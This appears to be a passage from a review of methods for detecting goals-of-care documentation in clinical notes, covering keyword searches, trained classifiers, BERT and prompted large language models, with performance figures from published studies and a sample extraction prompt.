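Those F1 scores reflect the combined work of the keywords and the reader. A hospital that used the same keywords without a reader should expect more false positives and therefore a lower score. The researchers also treated manual chart review as correct, although they call it unreliable, so some of the apparent false positives may be goals-of-care passages that the chart reviewers missed.

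*Forms or Free-Text* (2023) compared free-text notes with scanned documents and forms for 435 patients with cancer in three health systems, apparently the same patients. The keyword search, with a person checking the matches, found advance care planning documentation for 238 of them (54.7 percent). Scanned documents and forms existed for 187 (42.9 percent). For about one in six of those 187, the only documents on file were blank, incomplete, misfiled, unavailable or duplicates of an earlier mistake, so counting forms would overstate how many patients had usable ones.

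### Use in trials

VIDEO-PCE used ClinicalRegex for its primary outcome. The software showed the matching blocks of text to blinded research staff at each site. The team used training data sets throughout to keep the two sites' decisions consistent. Volandes and colleagues also reported the results by domain.

| Domain | Usual care | With educators |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 47.2% | 59.1% |
| Limits on life-sustaining treatment | 26.0% | 32.9% |
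| Palliative care | 14.6% | 34.3% |
| Hospice | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| Time-limited trials | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Palliative care rose most, and much of that rise probably reflects real activity, because the educators worked with each hospital's palliative care team and could prompt a consultation. But keyword searches can mislead in trials like this one, because the intervention can change the words people write as well as the conversations they have. Suppose 60 percent of patients had a documented conversation in both phases, and the search found 85 percent of those written up by ward doctors but 95 percent of those written up by specially trained staff. If trained staff wrote all the notes in the second phase, the measured rate would rise from 51 to 57 percent, although the true rate had stayed the same. Blinded readers couldn't correct this, because they would never see the missed conversations. A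 team can check for it by reading a random sample of unmatched notes from each phase.

*An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults*, published in 2025, used the same version of ClinicalRegex for 13,800 patients at 29 cancer clinics. The documentation rate was 25.3 percent with the intervention and 20.8 percent without it. The intervention included a communication course for clinicians, so the same concern applies if the course taught them new phrases to write down.

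In *Harnessing Natural Language Processing to Identify Documentation of Serious Illness Communication*, Smith, Sciacca and colleagues tested a similar semi-automated method at one centre on 196 patients with decompensated cirrhosis, liver disease so advanced that the organ can no longer cope. Doctors had evaluated all of them for a transplant, and all had died. The researchers searched 14,062 notes written between a year and three days before death. F1 was between 0.91 and 1.0 across four domains, and review took 6.8 minutes per patient, compared with 41.5 by hand. They found no documentation of serious illness communication for 48 percent of the patients, and the high F1 scores mean that missed passages can account for only a small part of that figure. The result is useful to a hospital that wants to know how often its liver patients die without such a conversation on record. Getting it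 by reading the notes manually would have taken about 136 hours.

### Why term lists travel badly

In *Variation in Serious Illness Communication among Surgical Patients Receiving Palliative Care*, Udelsman, Lee and colleagues (2019) used the same list of phrases to search the notes of two groups of surgical patients, 523 with advanced pancreatic cancer and 2,093 with life-threatening injuries. The list came from earlier work on advanced cancer.

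| | Pancreatic cancer | Trauma |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, code status | 94% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, goals of care | 93% | 50% |
| Specificity, code status | 99% | 100% |
| Specificity, goals of care | 100% | 100% |

The phrases still meant the same thing in the trauma notes, so false alarms stayed rare. But trauma clinicians also used other phrases, so the list missed half of their goals-of-care discussions. Mass General's *Discussions About Palliative Care Are Influenced by Type of Illness* describes some of the missed wording. Trauma notes more often recorded a decision to continue treatment, as in "wishes to remain full code", or a change of course, as in "ok to intubate". They also referred to family meetings and to an "ongoing discussion". This makes sense because an injured patient often can't speak, and the surgeon may have met the family that morning. A list drawn from cancer notes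 will contain more ways to say that a patient is stopping treatment than that a family hasn't decided yet.

The researchers added the missing phrases and checked the new list on 40 randomly chosen trauma patients. Sensitivity rose to 98 percent for code status and 100 percent for goals of care, and specificity stayed at 100 percent. When they applied the list to all the trauma patients, the share found to have had a goals-of-care discussion rose from 6 to 18 percent.

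That increase is larger than the earlier figures would predict. If the first list found half of the discussions and raised no false alarms, the true rate should have been about 13 percent. Either the first list missed more than half, or the new phrases match some text that isn't about goals of care. "Ongoing discussion," for example, could refer to the date of an operation. The check on 40 patients was too small to show which explanation is right. At a rate of 18 percent, about 33 of them would have had no discussion, and a list that classified all 33 correctly could still have a true specificity of only 90 percent, which would more than explain the gap.

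Even within cancer care, a keyword list may need revision. *Telemedicine-based serious illness conversations, healthcare utilization, and end of life care*, a study of patients with advanced lung cancer, started from a published ClinicalRegex library and revised it in several rounds, adding terms for family members and the state of the disease. Two readers then independently labelled the same 113 notes and reached a kappa of 0.70. Although the software had pointed them to the relevant passages, they disagreed about what some of those passages meant.

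Lindvall Lab advises users to test its old keyword lists on new data and expand them if necessary. A team can do this by reading a sample of notes from the new setting in full and recording every phrase the list missed. The team should then measure sensitivity on notes from different patients, since a list will do well on the notes its terms came from.

### When rules are still the right choice

Rules work well when clinicians nearly always use the same words, as with "POLST", "DNR" and "hospice". A search for these needs few terms. But finding "DNR" doesn't establish the patient's code status, since one record can contain contradictory entries.

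Keyword searches also suit work that other people have to inspect, because every match can be traced to a line in a list that a clinician can read and change without knowing any statistics. A trial team can set its list in advance and publish it, and another team can run it years later on the same notes and get the same matches. The human decisions that follow are less repeatable, as the kappa of 0.70 suggests.

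Cost is the other main reason to use them. A regular expression runs on an ordinary office computer, so a small hospital can search its notes without sending them anywhere. *Implementation of a rule-based algorithm to find patients*, a study of recruitment for cancer trials, found that such patterns greatly reduced the number of patients whose records staff had to review by hand. It recommends the approach where money is short or the data are sensitive. A team may still need to pay readers, because screened review of 10,000 patients at three minutes each takes 500 hours.

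Rules fail when people state their values in ordinary language. Kross reported that searching for "goals of care" alone misses most discussions, and a longer list of phrases helps only with wording that somebody has already thought of or seen. Large language models and classifiers trained on labelled notes can find some of the discussions that rules miss.

Keyword searches are also unlikely to miss conversations evenly across doctors. A doctor who writes "GOC discussed, pt DNR/DNI" will get credit for a conversation every time, while a colleague who records the patient's goals in the patient's own words may get none. A hospital that compared its doctors using a keyword search without human review would partly be measuring how often they use stock phrases.

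## Training a classifier on labelled notes

Supervised machine learning trains a classifier on labelled notes instead of relying on a term list. Researchers give a program several hundred or several thousand notes that people have labelled, and the program learns which features of the text go with a positive label. It can then score notes that nobody has read.

Most of the classifiers below date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers have since begun to use large language models zero-shot, with instructions but no labelled examples, a shift Zaidi and colleagues also describe. Researchers still usually compare newer models with the older classifiers, which are small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware.

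### Word counts and weights

The simplest classifier ignores word order. It turns each note into a list of counts, one for every word in the vocabulary, so researchers call the method a bag of words. Logistic regression then gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the note, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

In this formula, x₁ is the number of times the first word occurs, w₁ is its weight, and b is a starting value, which is low when positive notes are rare.

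Suppose training has produced a starting value of −4 and weights of 2.5 for "hospice", 1.8 for "palliative", 1.5 for "wishes", 0.8 for "family" and −1.2 for "radiotherapy", with zero for everything else. "Family asked about hospice and her wishes" then totals 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69. "Ruth has finished palliative radiotherapy to her hip", which the keyword rules wrongly flagged, totals −3.4, which gives a probability of 0.03. "Radiotherapy" has a negative weight because it was more common in notes without a discussion, so nobody had to write an exception for it.

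Training looks for the weights that fit the human labels best. With tens of thousands of words and only a few hundred positive notes, some weights will fit by accident. If one patient's surname appears only in positive notes, for example, it could get a large weight that is useless for the next patient. Regularization discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights, so that training minimises

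−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |w|

where y is 1 for a positive note and 0 for a negative one. The first part measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels, and the second grows with the size of the weights. A larger λ pushes more weights to zero, leaving mainly the words that help across many notes. Some versions penalise the squares of the weights instead.

Ignoring word order does less harm in detection than in extraction. "Ruth wants comfort care, not intubation" and "Ruth wants intubation, not comfort care" contain the same words. A detector should flag both, but single-word counts can't show which treatment she wanted.

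In *Identifying Goals of Care Conversations in the Electronic Health Record*, Lee, Brumback and colleagues (2021) trained and tested a program on 3,183 notes from 1,426 seriously ill patients. Reviewers had found goals-of-care discussions in 689 of the notes. They divided the notes at random into training and test sets 100 times, so that the result would not depend on a single split. Mean sensitivity was 82.3 percent and mean specificity was 97.4 percent. The program did better on inpatient notes than on outpatient notes, possibly because hospital conversations more often concern a few treatments with standard names. The weaker performance on outpatient notes would be a drawback for Ruth, whose fullest statement is in a clinic note.

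The classifier had a positive likelihood ratio of about 32, meaning that a positive result multiplied the odds that a note contained a discussion by that amount. The researchers had selected the notes deliberately, and 22 percent of them contained a discussion. At that rate, the positive predictive value is about 90 percent. If only 2.3 percent of the notes contained one, it would fall to about 43 percent.

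Uyeda, Curtis and colleagues (2022), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of three natural language processing modeling approaches*, used 4,391 inpatient notes from 150 patients. Of these notes, 99 (2.3%) contained a goals-of-care discussion. They fitted regularized logistic regression to three kinds of features: word counts, rule-based features, and a hybrid of the two. They tested each version with leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model with one part of the data held back and then tests it on that part. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of notes someone would have to open to find 69 of the 99 that contained a discussion.

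| Features | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve | Positive predictive value at 70% sensitivity | Notes to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.907 | 0.505 | 16.2% | About 430 |
| Rules | 0.948 | 0.579 | 50.4% | About 140 |
| Hybrid | 0.965 | 0.599 | 49.3% | About 140 |

Five out of six flagged notes were false alarms, despite an area under the ROC curve of 0.907. The rules probably helped because they encode what clinicians already know, and 99 examples are too few to learn a vocabulary from. Adding word counts to the rules made little further difference.

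Uyeda and colleagues also read 70 misclassified notes for linguistic features that might explain the errors. They offer the patterns they found as hypotheses about why word counts and rules differed, and they attribute the limited performance to the rarity of goals-of-care content. Note length probably contributes too. In a note of a thousand words, "family", "home" and "comfortable" can appear in three unrelated paragraphs, and a bag-of-words model adds their weights as if they were in one sentence.

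### Neural networks on word sequences

A neural network can take into account which words appear near each other. In *Identification of Serious Illness Conversations in Unstructured Clinical Notes* (2018), Chien, Shi and colleagues reported what they believed was the first use of deep learning for this task. They adapted NeuroNER, a program for marking names and similar items in text. It represents each word as a list of numbers and passes the words in order through a long short-term memory network, which keeps a running summary of the words so far. The program then labels the relevant words, and a note counted as positive if it contained any labelled word.

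The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Physicians had written them in the first 48 hours of an admission that ended in the patient's death. Four clinicians labelled 641 notes. At least two labelled each note, and another checked the result. The researchers used 449 notes for training and 192 for validation.

Each of five domains had its own network, because NeuroNER could give a word only one label. The main domain, "patient care preferences", covered goals-of-care conversations and limits on code status, so it was broader than the Washington definition. For that domain, the network had an F1 of 92.0 out of 100, with sensitivity of 93.5 percent, specificity of 91.0 percent and positive predictive value of 90.5 percent.

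Chien and colleagues compared the network with a regular-expression search of the same notes. A clinician had chosen the search terms, guided by how often each appeared inside and outside labelled text. The network had the higher F1 in all five domains. The difference was statistically significant for care preferences, goals-of-care conversations and communication with the family, all of which vary considerably in wording. The network's advantage was less certain for code status, which notes mostly record as "DNR" or "full code".

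Two features of the test inflated the network's results. The researchers stopped training when the score on the validation notes had not improved for ten rounds, so they used the same notes to help choose the model and to test it. Positive notes were also common. The published figures imply that they made up about 48 percent of the validation notes, because the researchers had selected patients who died to ensure there were enough positive examples. If only 7 percent of notes were positive, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 44 percent.

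The high rate of positive notes also matters for the study's most encouraging practical result, that performance levelled off at about 200 training notes. If nearly half of those notes were positive, they included roughly 95 positive examples. A team sampling at random from notes like those Uyeda and colleagues used would have to label about 4,200 to find that many.

Chien and colleagues also concluded that the network outperformed individual clinicians, whose sensitivity against the final labels ranged from 77 to 92 percent. Some of the network's apparent false positives were passages that the clinicians had missed. This is good evidence that a single reader is a poor reference standard, but weaker evidence that software understands the notes better than people do, since people wrote the labels it learned from. Chan, Chien, Moseley and others published a related article in *Palliative Medicine*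 in 2019, *Deep learning algorithms to identify documentation of serious illness conversations during intensive care unit admissions*. Later classifier studies cite both articles as forerunners.

### BERT, from pretraining to a patient's score

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can learn a great deal about language before it is trained on labelled notes. In pretraining, a program hides some of the words in a text and adjusts the model until it predicts them well from the words on either side. Given "Ruth does not want a breathing ____", a well-trained model should favour "tube" or "machine". The hidden word serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand.

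The original BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia and about 11,000 unpublished books. Other researchers continued the pretraining on biomedical articles and then on 2.1 million notes from MIMIC-III. The resulting model, Bio+ClinicalBERT, is free to download. Lee and colleagues used it to build the Washington model in six steps.

1. **Tokens.** A program divided each note into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It broke up any word outside the vocabulary, so a median note of 1,070 words became 2,377 tokens.
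2. **Passages.** BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the median note would have needed at least five passages. The program cut wherever it found certain patterns of white space and produced far more than that, about 43 per note. If a stretch of text over the limit had no such break, the program divided it evenly.
3. **Context.** BERT represents each token as 768 numbers and revises them in 12 successive layers, using the other tokens in the passage. "Palliative" therefore ends up with different numbers in "palliative radiotherapy" and "agrees to see palliative".
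4. **Classification layer.** The researchers added a final layer that turns BERT's output for a passage into a probability. It does much the same job as logistic regression, but with learned features in place of word counts.
5. **Fine-tuning.** Training then adjusted the new layer and BERT's roughly 110 million existing parameters together, to fit the abstractors' labels.
6. **Highest score.** The probability for a note was the highest probability of any passage in it, and the probability for a patient was the highest in any of their notes.

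Splitting notes into passages can separate text from the context needed to understand it. If Ruth's doctor types "What matters most to her:" and, after a gap, "Home, and her garden", the model may receive the second passage without the heading that explains it. The Washington passages did not overlap, so none included text from the one before. A Minnesota team reduced this problem by giving BERT the preceding sentence along with the one being classified.

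Using the highest passage score as the note's score fits the definition, since a single passage is enough to make a note positive. Suppose one of the 43 passages in a note scores 0.91 and the rest score 0.02. The average would be only 0.04, so the discussion would probably be missed. But using the maximum also makes false positives more likely in long records. In the later Washington trial, patients had about 1,050 passages each. If every passage without a discussion had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a falsely high score, independently of the others, about 65 percent of patients with no discussion would have at least one such score. A detector therefore has to be extremely specific at passage level to be useful at patient level, and it will tend to raise more false alarms about people with long hospital stays.

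The Washington model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.962 for notes in that trial, and the researchers later used it to select passages for human review. All its positive training examples came from the records of 34 patients, so most of the variety those records lacked had to come from pretraining.

### Classifying what a discussion contains

A doctor who sees only a "discussion present" flag still has to find out whether the discussion concerned the patient's fears, prognosis or surrogate. Several teams have also tried to classify what was discussed, which *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients* describes as more challenging than detecting a discussion.

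Davoudi, Tissot and colleagues, in *Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Serious Illness Communication with Oncology Patients*, took their labels from a template instead of labelling any entries by hand. Clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer centre had used the template to record conversations under nine headings, three about prognosis and six about goals, each with preset answers and a comment box. The researchers took 8,695 entries from the notes of 3,563 patients with advanced cancer and labelled each entry with its heading. Such labels are called weak because nobody has checked them, and a clinician may well have typed a remark about fears under "trade-offs".

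The researchers compared how well four methods distinguished goals from prognosis. XGBoost, which builds a model in stages that each correct the errors left by the previous ones, had the best F1 scores, 0.91 for goals and 0.86 for prognosis. It often uses decision trees, but the researchers ran it in a linear mode, which made it similar to logistic regression. Bio+ClinicalBERT and the original BERT both scored lower, and the original BERT's F1 for prognosis was no more than about 0.75. The comments were often short phrases, which may have given both versions of BERT too little context.

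As a baseline for those scores, a program that labelled every comment "goals" would have had an F1 of 0.76 for that category, because goals made up 61 percent of the comments. Davoudi and colleagues also used logistic regression to separate the nine headings, which was harder. The F1 was 0.71 for the abilities a patient considered critical, 0.63 for trade-offs and 0.60 for what the clinician had said about prognosis. Every entry came from a form about serious illness, so the study did not test whether the classifier could find relevant sentences among unrelated text such as blood results.

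*Advanced Care Planning Content Encoding with Natural Language Processing*, by Knoll, Gunderson and colleagues, used whole notes, but only from palliative care. Four people at the University of Minnesota labelled 250 notes, containing 76,712 sentences, for five themes. All four labelled the same 50 notes, and their overall Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.753. The team then fine-tuned BERT and tested it with five-fold cross-validation, which holds back a different fifth of the notes each time. The F1 for finding a sentence with any of the themes was 0.80.

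| Theme | Agreement between people on sentences (kappa) | BERT's F1, sentences | BERT's F1, notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents, including DNR/DNI | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Decision-making | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Prognosis | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Goals, critical abilities and trade-offs | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Understanding of the illness | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

BERT did best on the themes that people agreed about and worst on those they found hardest to label. A larger model might not help much with the "understanding" theme, because part of the problem is the labels. Bio+ClinicalBERT did no better overall than the original BERT, so the extra medical pretraining helped little on this task.

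Only 1.2 percent of sentences concerned goals, critical abilities or trade-offs. Negative sentences outnumbered these positive ones 82 to 1, so Knoll and colleagues weighted an error on a positive sentence 82 times as heavily as an error on a negative one. The model then found 75 percent of the sentences on this theme, but about half of the sentences it flagged were not about it.

The note-level scores look better partly because most palliative care notes mention these subjects somewhere. BERT flagged at least one theme in 93.6 percent of the hospital system's 12,711 palliative care notes. Judging by its precision, about 84 percent of the notes contained one. A program that flagged every note would therefore have an F1 of about 0.91, not far below BERT's 0.95. The sentence-level scores are a better guide to how well a program can show a doctor the right sentence.

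Duke University researchers Greene, Broadwater and colleagues (2025) examined the content of goals-of-care notes to see whether fuller documentation was associated with different care at the end of life. Their paper, *Using Natural Language Processing to Assess Goals-of-Care Conversations for Patients With Cancer*, covers 2,031 patients who had died with cancer and had a goals-of-care note from their last year of life. The abstract describes NLP software that "searched for" eight components in those notes. This wording suggests a search for terms more than a trained classifier, and the abstract gives no accuracy figures for the software.

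Family involvement appeared in the notes of 75.0 percent of patients, goals in 72.0 percent, prognostic disclosure in 45.2 percent and fears in 21.1 percent. Only 5.4 percent had all eight components. Clinicians may raise fears least often, or describe them in the most varied words. Distinguishing these explanations would require a sensitivity figure for each component.

*Using Natural Language Processing to Qualitatively Assess Goals of Care Conversations*, a poster by Greene, Broadwater and colleagues, reports rates of aggressive end-of-life care. The researchers counted care as aggressive if the patient had chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life, no hospice care, or hospice care for three days or less. Care was aggressive for 73.2 percent of patients with none of the components, about 61 percent of those with at least one, and 50.3 percent of those with at least seven. After adjustment,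 patients with six or fewer components had 2.13 times the odds of aggressive care compared with those with seven or eight.

The poster concludes that fuller documentation "impacts" the end of life, but a retrospective comparison cannot establish that effect. A patient who deteriorates suddenly has less time for both a long conversation and hospice. In the same analysis, referral to inpatient palliative care was associated with nearly twice the odds of aggressive care, probably because the people referred in hospital were already in crisis, not because the referrals caused it. Similar differences between patients could explain some of the result for documentation.

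### What the labels cost

In the Washington project, abstractors spent 287 hours labelling the 4,642 training notes. That is less than four minutes per note but about 50 minutes per positive note, because most notes were negative. Fatigue limited the abstractors to about three hours of labelling a day. Labelling the validation notes took another 204 hours, and Lee and colleagues spent more than 500 hours on software development.

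Most of the roughly 990 hours would be needed however many patients were studied, so a classifier saves time only on a large enough job. Reading the complete notes of the 159 validation patients took about 1.3 hours per patient. At that pace, a team could read the notes of about 770 patients in 990 hours. Reading the charts would therefore be faster for a single study of 300 patients, but a classifier could save time for a team planning several large trials.

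In active learning, a model trained on a few labels helps select the examples that people label next, typically those it classifies with low confidence, so that they spend less time on obviously negative text. In *Detecting Goals of Care Conversations in Clinical Notes with Active Learning*, Weissenbacher, Courtright and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a combination of five classifiers to find goals-of-care discussions outside the note types meant for them. One classifier was based on rules, one on features such as word counts, and three on transformers, the family of models that includes BERT. Active learning reduced annotation effort by 70 percent and improved performance.

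Even so, the note-level F1 was only 0.629. The combined classifier found 13 of the 18 positive notes in the test set and wrongly flagged 13 of the 158 others, though those counts would give an F1 of 0.59. Weissenbacher and colleagues judged that this performance might be good enough to help clinicians at the bedside find documented conversations, but not to measure a trial's outcome. With only 18 positive notes in the test set, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 50 to 90 percent.

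### Sharing a model and changing a template

Lee and colleagues trained the Washington model on identifiable patient records and consider it not yet portable to other hospitals because of the privacy risk. A trained model can retain traces of its training text. In a bag-of-words classifier, the vocabulary can include patients' surnames. Traces in a neural network are harder to see, which also makes it harder to prove that there are none. Bio+ClinicalBERT is easier to distribute because the clinical notes used to train it had been de-identified. Another hospital can start from that model and the published codebook, but it still has to label its own notes.

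It would probably need to do so even without the privacy problem. Chien and colleagues expected that a model would need further training at each institution because record software and note structure differ. Lee and colleagues caution that their model, trained and tested in one health system, may not perform as well elsewhere.

The same thing can happen inside one hospital when somebody changes a template. Suppose Ruth's hospital adds the heading "Family wishes" to every progress note. With the weights from the earlier example, those two words add 2.3 to every note's total. The line about palliative radiotherapy goes from a probability of 0.03 to 0.25, although nobody has discussed goals of care. The effect could be more abrupt with BERT and the highest-score rule, because if the heading forms a passage of its own and scores above the threshold, every note that contains it is classified as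 positive, and so is every patient with such a note.

Removing a template can cause the classifier to miss goals-of-care conversations. If most of the positive training notes had the conversation under a standard heading, the classifier may have relied on the heading and given too little weight to the words beneath it. A manager looking at the monthly figures could then conclude that clinicians had stopped having these conversations, when they were still recording them without the heading.

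With keyword rules, someone can usually fix such a problem by editing one line. With a classifier, the team can sometimes use a filter to delete a known heading before scoring, but otherwise it has to label notes written on the new template and retrain. It will notice the need sooner if it tracks the share of notes flagged each week and, after any sudden change, reads a sample of both flagged and unflagged notes. The people who design the templates should also know about the classifier so that they can warn the team before a new template goes live.

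## Prompting a large language model

A large language model (LLM) can apply a codebook written in ordinary English. Developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and then train it further to follow instructions. The user supplies a prompt containing the instructions and a clinical note, and the model produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time. If a team changes its definition of a goals-of-care discussion, it can rewrite a sentence of the prompt, whereas a classifier would need new labels and another round of training.

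A team that prompts a large language model still needs labelled notes to check the model's answers. In the Washington project, zero-shot use would have saved the 287 hours that abstractors spent on training labels, but not the 204 they spent on validation labels.

### Writing the prompt

The team has to decide how much text to send at a time. Sending a whole note keeps a statement together with its heading and date. Sending only the passages found by a keyword search costs less and leaves out much irrelevant text, but no prompt can recover a passage the search missed, such as the sentence about Ruth's garden.

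The definitions can come almost directly from the codebook, including its near-misses. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioural health notes, says early prompts led to errors on denials of suicidal thoughts and on past symptoms, so the developers added explicit rules about what to include and exclude. For goals of care, the most useful rules to copy are probably those human readers needed, such as how to treat code status on its own or an old planning document. Some teams also add a few labelled passages as examples, which makes the method few-shot instead of zero-shot.

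A fixed output format lets a program read the answers. Many teams use JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and their values. Without a fixed format, someone or something else may have to interpret the answer. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) used 46 models to label 380 notes for 29 diagnoses. Some models did not follow the instruction to end with "yes" or "no", so the researchers used another language model to convert the answers.

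The prompt should also require an exact quotation for each answer, so that a reader can check it without searching the whole note. It should allow "not documented" as an answer, because otherwise the model has to choose a value even when the note contains nothing relevant. *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information* (Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used "Not stated" for this purpose.

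This short prompt follows the Washington rule that code status alone is not a discussion. The note at the end is invented.

```
Extract goals-of-care information from the clinical note below.
Use only what the note states. Do not guess a wish from a diagnosis.

discussion
  "yes": during this admission, someone talked with the patient or
         surrogate about values, goals or treatment preferences.
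         Code status alone does not count.
  "no":  the note states that no such discussion took place.
  "not_documented": the note does not address this.

code_status
  "full_code", "DNR", "DNI", "DNR_and_DNI", "unclear" or
  "not_documented". Record the patient's status, not a relative's.
  Use "unclear" if entries conflict.

surrogate
  The person who will decide if the patient cannot, or
  "not_documented". Being present at a conversation does not
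  make someone the surrogate.

For each answer, copy the exact words that support it. If no words
support an answer, return "not_documented" and an empty quote.
Return only JSON, with a "value" and a "quote" for each field.

Note:
Talked with Ruth this morning, daughter at bedside. Ruth says being
at home matters more to her than extra time. She chooses DNR/DNI.
Her sister was full code and died in intensive care.
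```

A correct output would be:

```
{
  "discussion": {
    "value": "yes",
    "quote": "being at home matters more to her than extra time"
  },
  "code_status": {
    "value": "DNR_and_DNI",
    "quote": "She chooses DNR/DNI"
  },
  "surrogate": {
    "value": "not_documented",
    "quote": ""
  }
}
```

Ruth named her daughter as her surrogate in her advance directive two years ago. But the model did not receive the directive, which is a scanned document, and this note records only that her daughter was present. "Not documented" therefore refers only to the text in the prompt, and a screen that displayed it as "no surrogate" would mislead the doctor.

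Teams nearly always revise a prompt after seeing its mistakes, so they need one set of labelled notes for revision and another for the final test. The behavioural health tutorial reports that its prompt for suicidal and self-injurious thoughts gave the same counts every time the developers ran it on their development notes: 50 true positives, 45 true negatives, five false positives and no false negatives. This shows that the output was repeatable, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the false positives were repeated too and the developers had used the same notes to improve the prompt.

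### How well models find discussions

The best evidence on detection comes from *Assessment of a zero-shot large language model in measuring documented goals-of-care discussions* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025), posted as a preprint in May 2025 and since published in a journal. It compared Llama 3.3, a model from Meta that anyone can download, with the Washington classifier, the BERT model that Lee and colleagues had trained on 4,642 labelled notes. The test set covered 617 seriously ill hospital patients whose records neither model had been trained on.

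| | Llama 3.3, zero-shot | BERT, trained on labelled notes |
|---|---|---|
| Area under ROC curve | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| Highest F1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two models performed almost equally well. Goals-of-care discussions made up less than 1 percent of the text in the researchers' collections and appeared in 7 to 10 percent of notes, so the result does not depend on an unrealistically large share of positive examples. The F1 scores are the highest that each model reached at any threshold, and a team that fixes its threshold in advance should expect a slightly lower score. Both models were tested on records from the Washington trials, which favours BERT because it had been trained on notes from the same health system. This makes Llama's result more impressive, but the test does not show how well either model would do elsewhere.

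*Large Language Models to Identify Advance Care Planning in Patients With Advanced Cancer*, by Agaronnik, Manz and others, found that a prompted model performed about as well as a rule-based keyword method. According to Ekbote and colleagues, the prompted model took far less work to set up.

Results vary much more when the model has to identify particular topics. At Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Agaronnik, Davis and Sounack used a secure tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for six kinds of communication that the American Society of Clinical Oncology recommends. They compared its answers with chart review for 134 notes from 30 patients with advanced cancer. Depending on the topic, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent and specificity from 32 to 99 percent.

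A specificity of 32 percent means that the model wrongly flagged about two thirds of the notes that lacked that subject. Averaging the results for all six subjects would have obscured this. The researchers hope to give oncologists feedback on subjects they still need to raise. A false positive could be worse than a miss here, because the oncologist would get no reminder about a conversation that never happened. With only 30 patients, the figures for individual subjects are also fairly uncertain.

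The Providence health system has connected a model to its record system. Unger, Gonzales and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Conversation in a Haystack*, tried several OpenAI models and got the best results from GPT-4o, with a specificity of 95 percent, accuracy of 89 percent and F1 of 0.74. These figures imply that about 23 percent of the test notes contained a goals-of-care discussion, that the model found about 69 percent of them, and that about 80 percent of its positive results were correct. The team had adjusted the system for specificity and accuracy, which makes sense for tracking how often clinicians document these discussions. But a doctor using it to search for one patient's wishes would miss about three in ten of the notes that recorded them.

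A prompt may also perform differently at another hospital. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* gives an example from a simpler task, identifying patients who had recently lived in a care home. In the first group of patients, 78 percent of the model's positive results were correct. With the same prompt at Johns Hopkins, only 40 percent were, although sensitivity hardly changed. Care-home residents were less common there, which alone would have lowered the figure to about 67 percent. The rest of the fall came from a higher false-positive rate. Revising the prompt raised the figure to 52 percent, so the second hospital needed its own labelled notes even though it did not need to train a model.

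### Extracting what the patient wanted

In the San Diego study, Ekbote and colleagues used a large language model to summarise goals-of-care notes rather than find them. The 100 notes each came from a different patient. Nurses summarised each note under four headings, and the researchers prompted Mistral 24.07 to do the same. They had also tried Llama 3.1, but dropped it after a pilot because its results were less consistent.

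To compare the two summaries, the researchers used BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical articles. It turned each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the nurse's embedding, **a**, and the model's, **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. It averaged 0.814 for code status, 0.781 for completed planning documents, 0.770 for the patient's priorities and 0.609 for the decision-maker.

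An average similarity of 0.814 measures how close the embeddings are, not the share of code statuses that were correct. "DNR" and "full code" are opposite instructions, but clinicians write them in the same places and among the same words, so their embeddings can be very similar. In a simplified embedding of three numbers, the first could represent how much the text concerns resuscitation, the second how much it reads like an order, and the third whether it is for or against resuscitation. "DNR" might be (0.9, 0.4, −0.2) and "full code" (0.9, 0.4, 0.2). Their dot product is 0.93 and each has a squared length of 1.01, which gives a similarity of 0.92. A record with the two swapped could therefore score above the average of 0.814.

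BioBERT's embeddings have 768 numbers and nobody can tell what each one represents, so the similarity of a real pair could be higher or lower than this. But the average alone can't rule out swaps. Two correct answers could also have a low similarity, such as "daughter" and "her eldest child, who holds the health care proxy". The low score for decision-makers may therefore overstate how often the model was wrong, although the researchers did find notes in which it struggled to identify the right person. They suggest that indirect mentions and varied terms caused the difficulty.

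Code status has only a few possible values, so a team can count how often the model returned each one for each correct answer, which would show every DNR that the model returned as full code. For free-text goals, a person needs to compare the summary with the note. The San Diego team did this for 20 notes. A hospital physician scored the nurses' and the model's summaries without knowing which were which, and gave the nurses' an average of 4 out of 5 and the model's 3. This is better evidence than the similarity scores because the physician read the notes, but it comes from one person and does not distinguish dangerous errors from incomplete answers.

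Models can also give too much credit when they rate the quality of a conversation. In a hospital-medicine abstract from 2026, researchers used a Qwen model to score advance care planning notes on nine yes-or-no items, such as whether the note recorded the patient's fears. On 52 test notes, the model agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 80 percent of the items. Its average score was 7.05 out of 9, while the reviewers' was 4.97. The model disagreed with the reviewers on slightly under two items per note on average, so nearly all of the disagreements must have been items that it credited and they did not. The gaps were widest for fears and for the abilities a patient would need for an acceptable quality of life.

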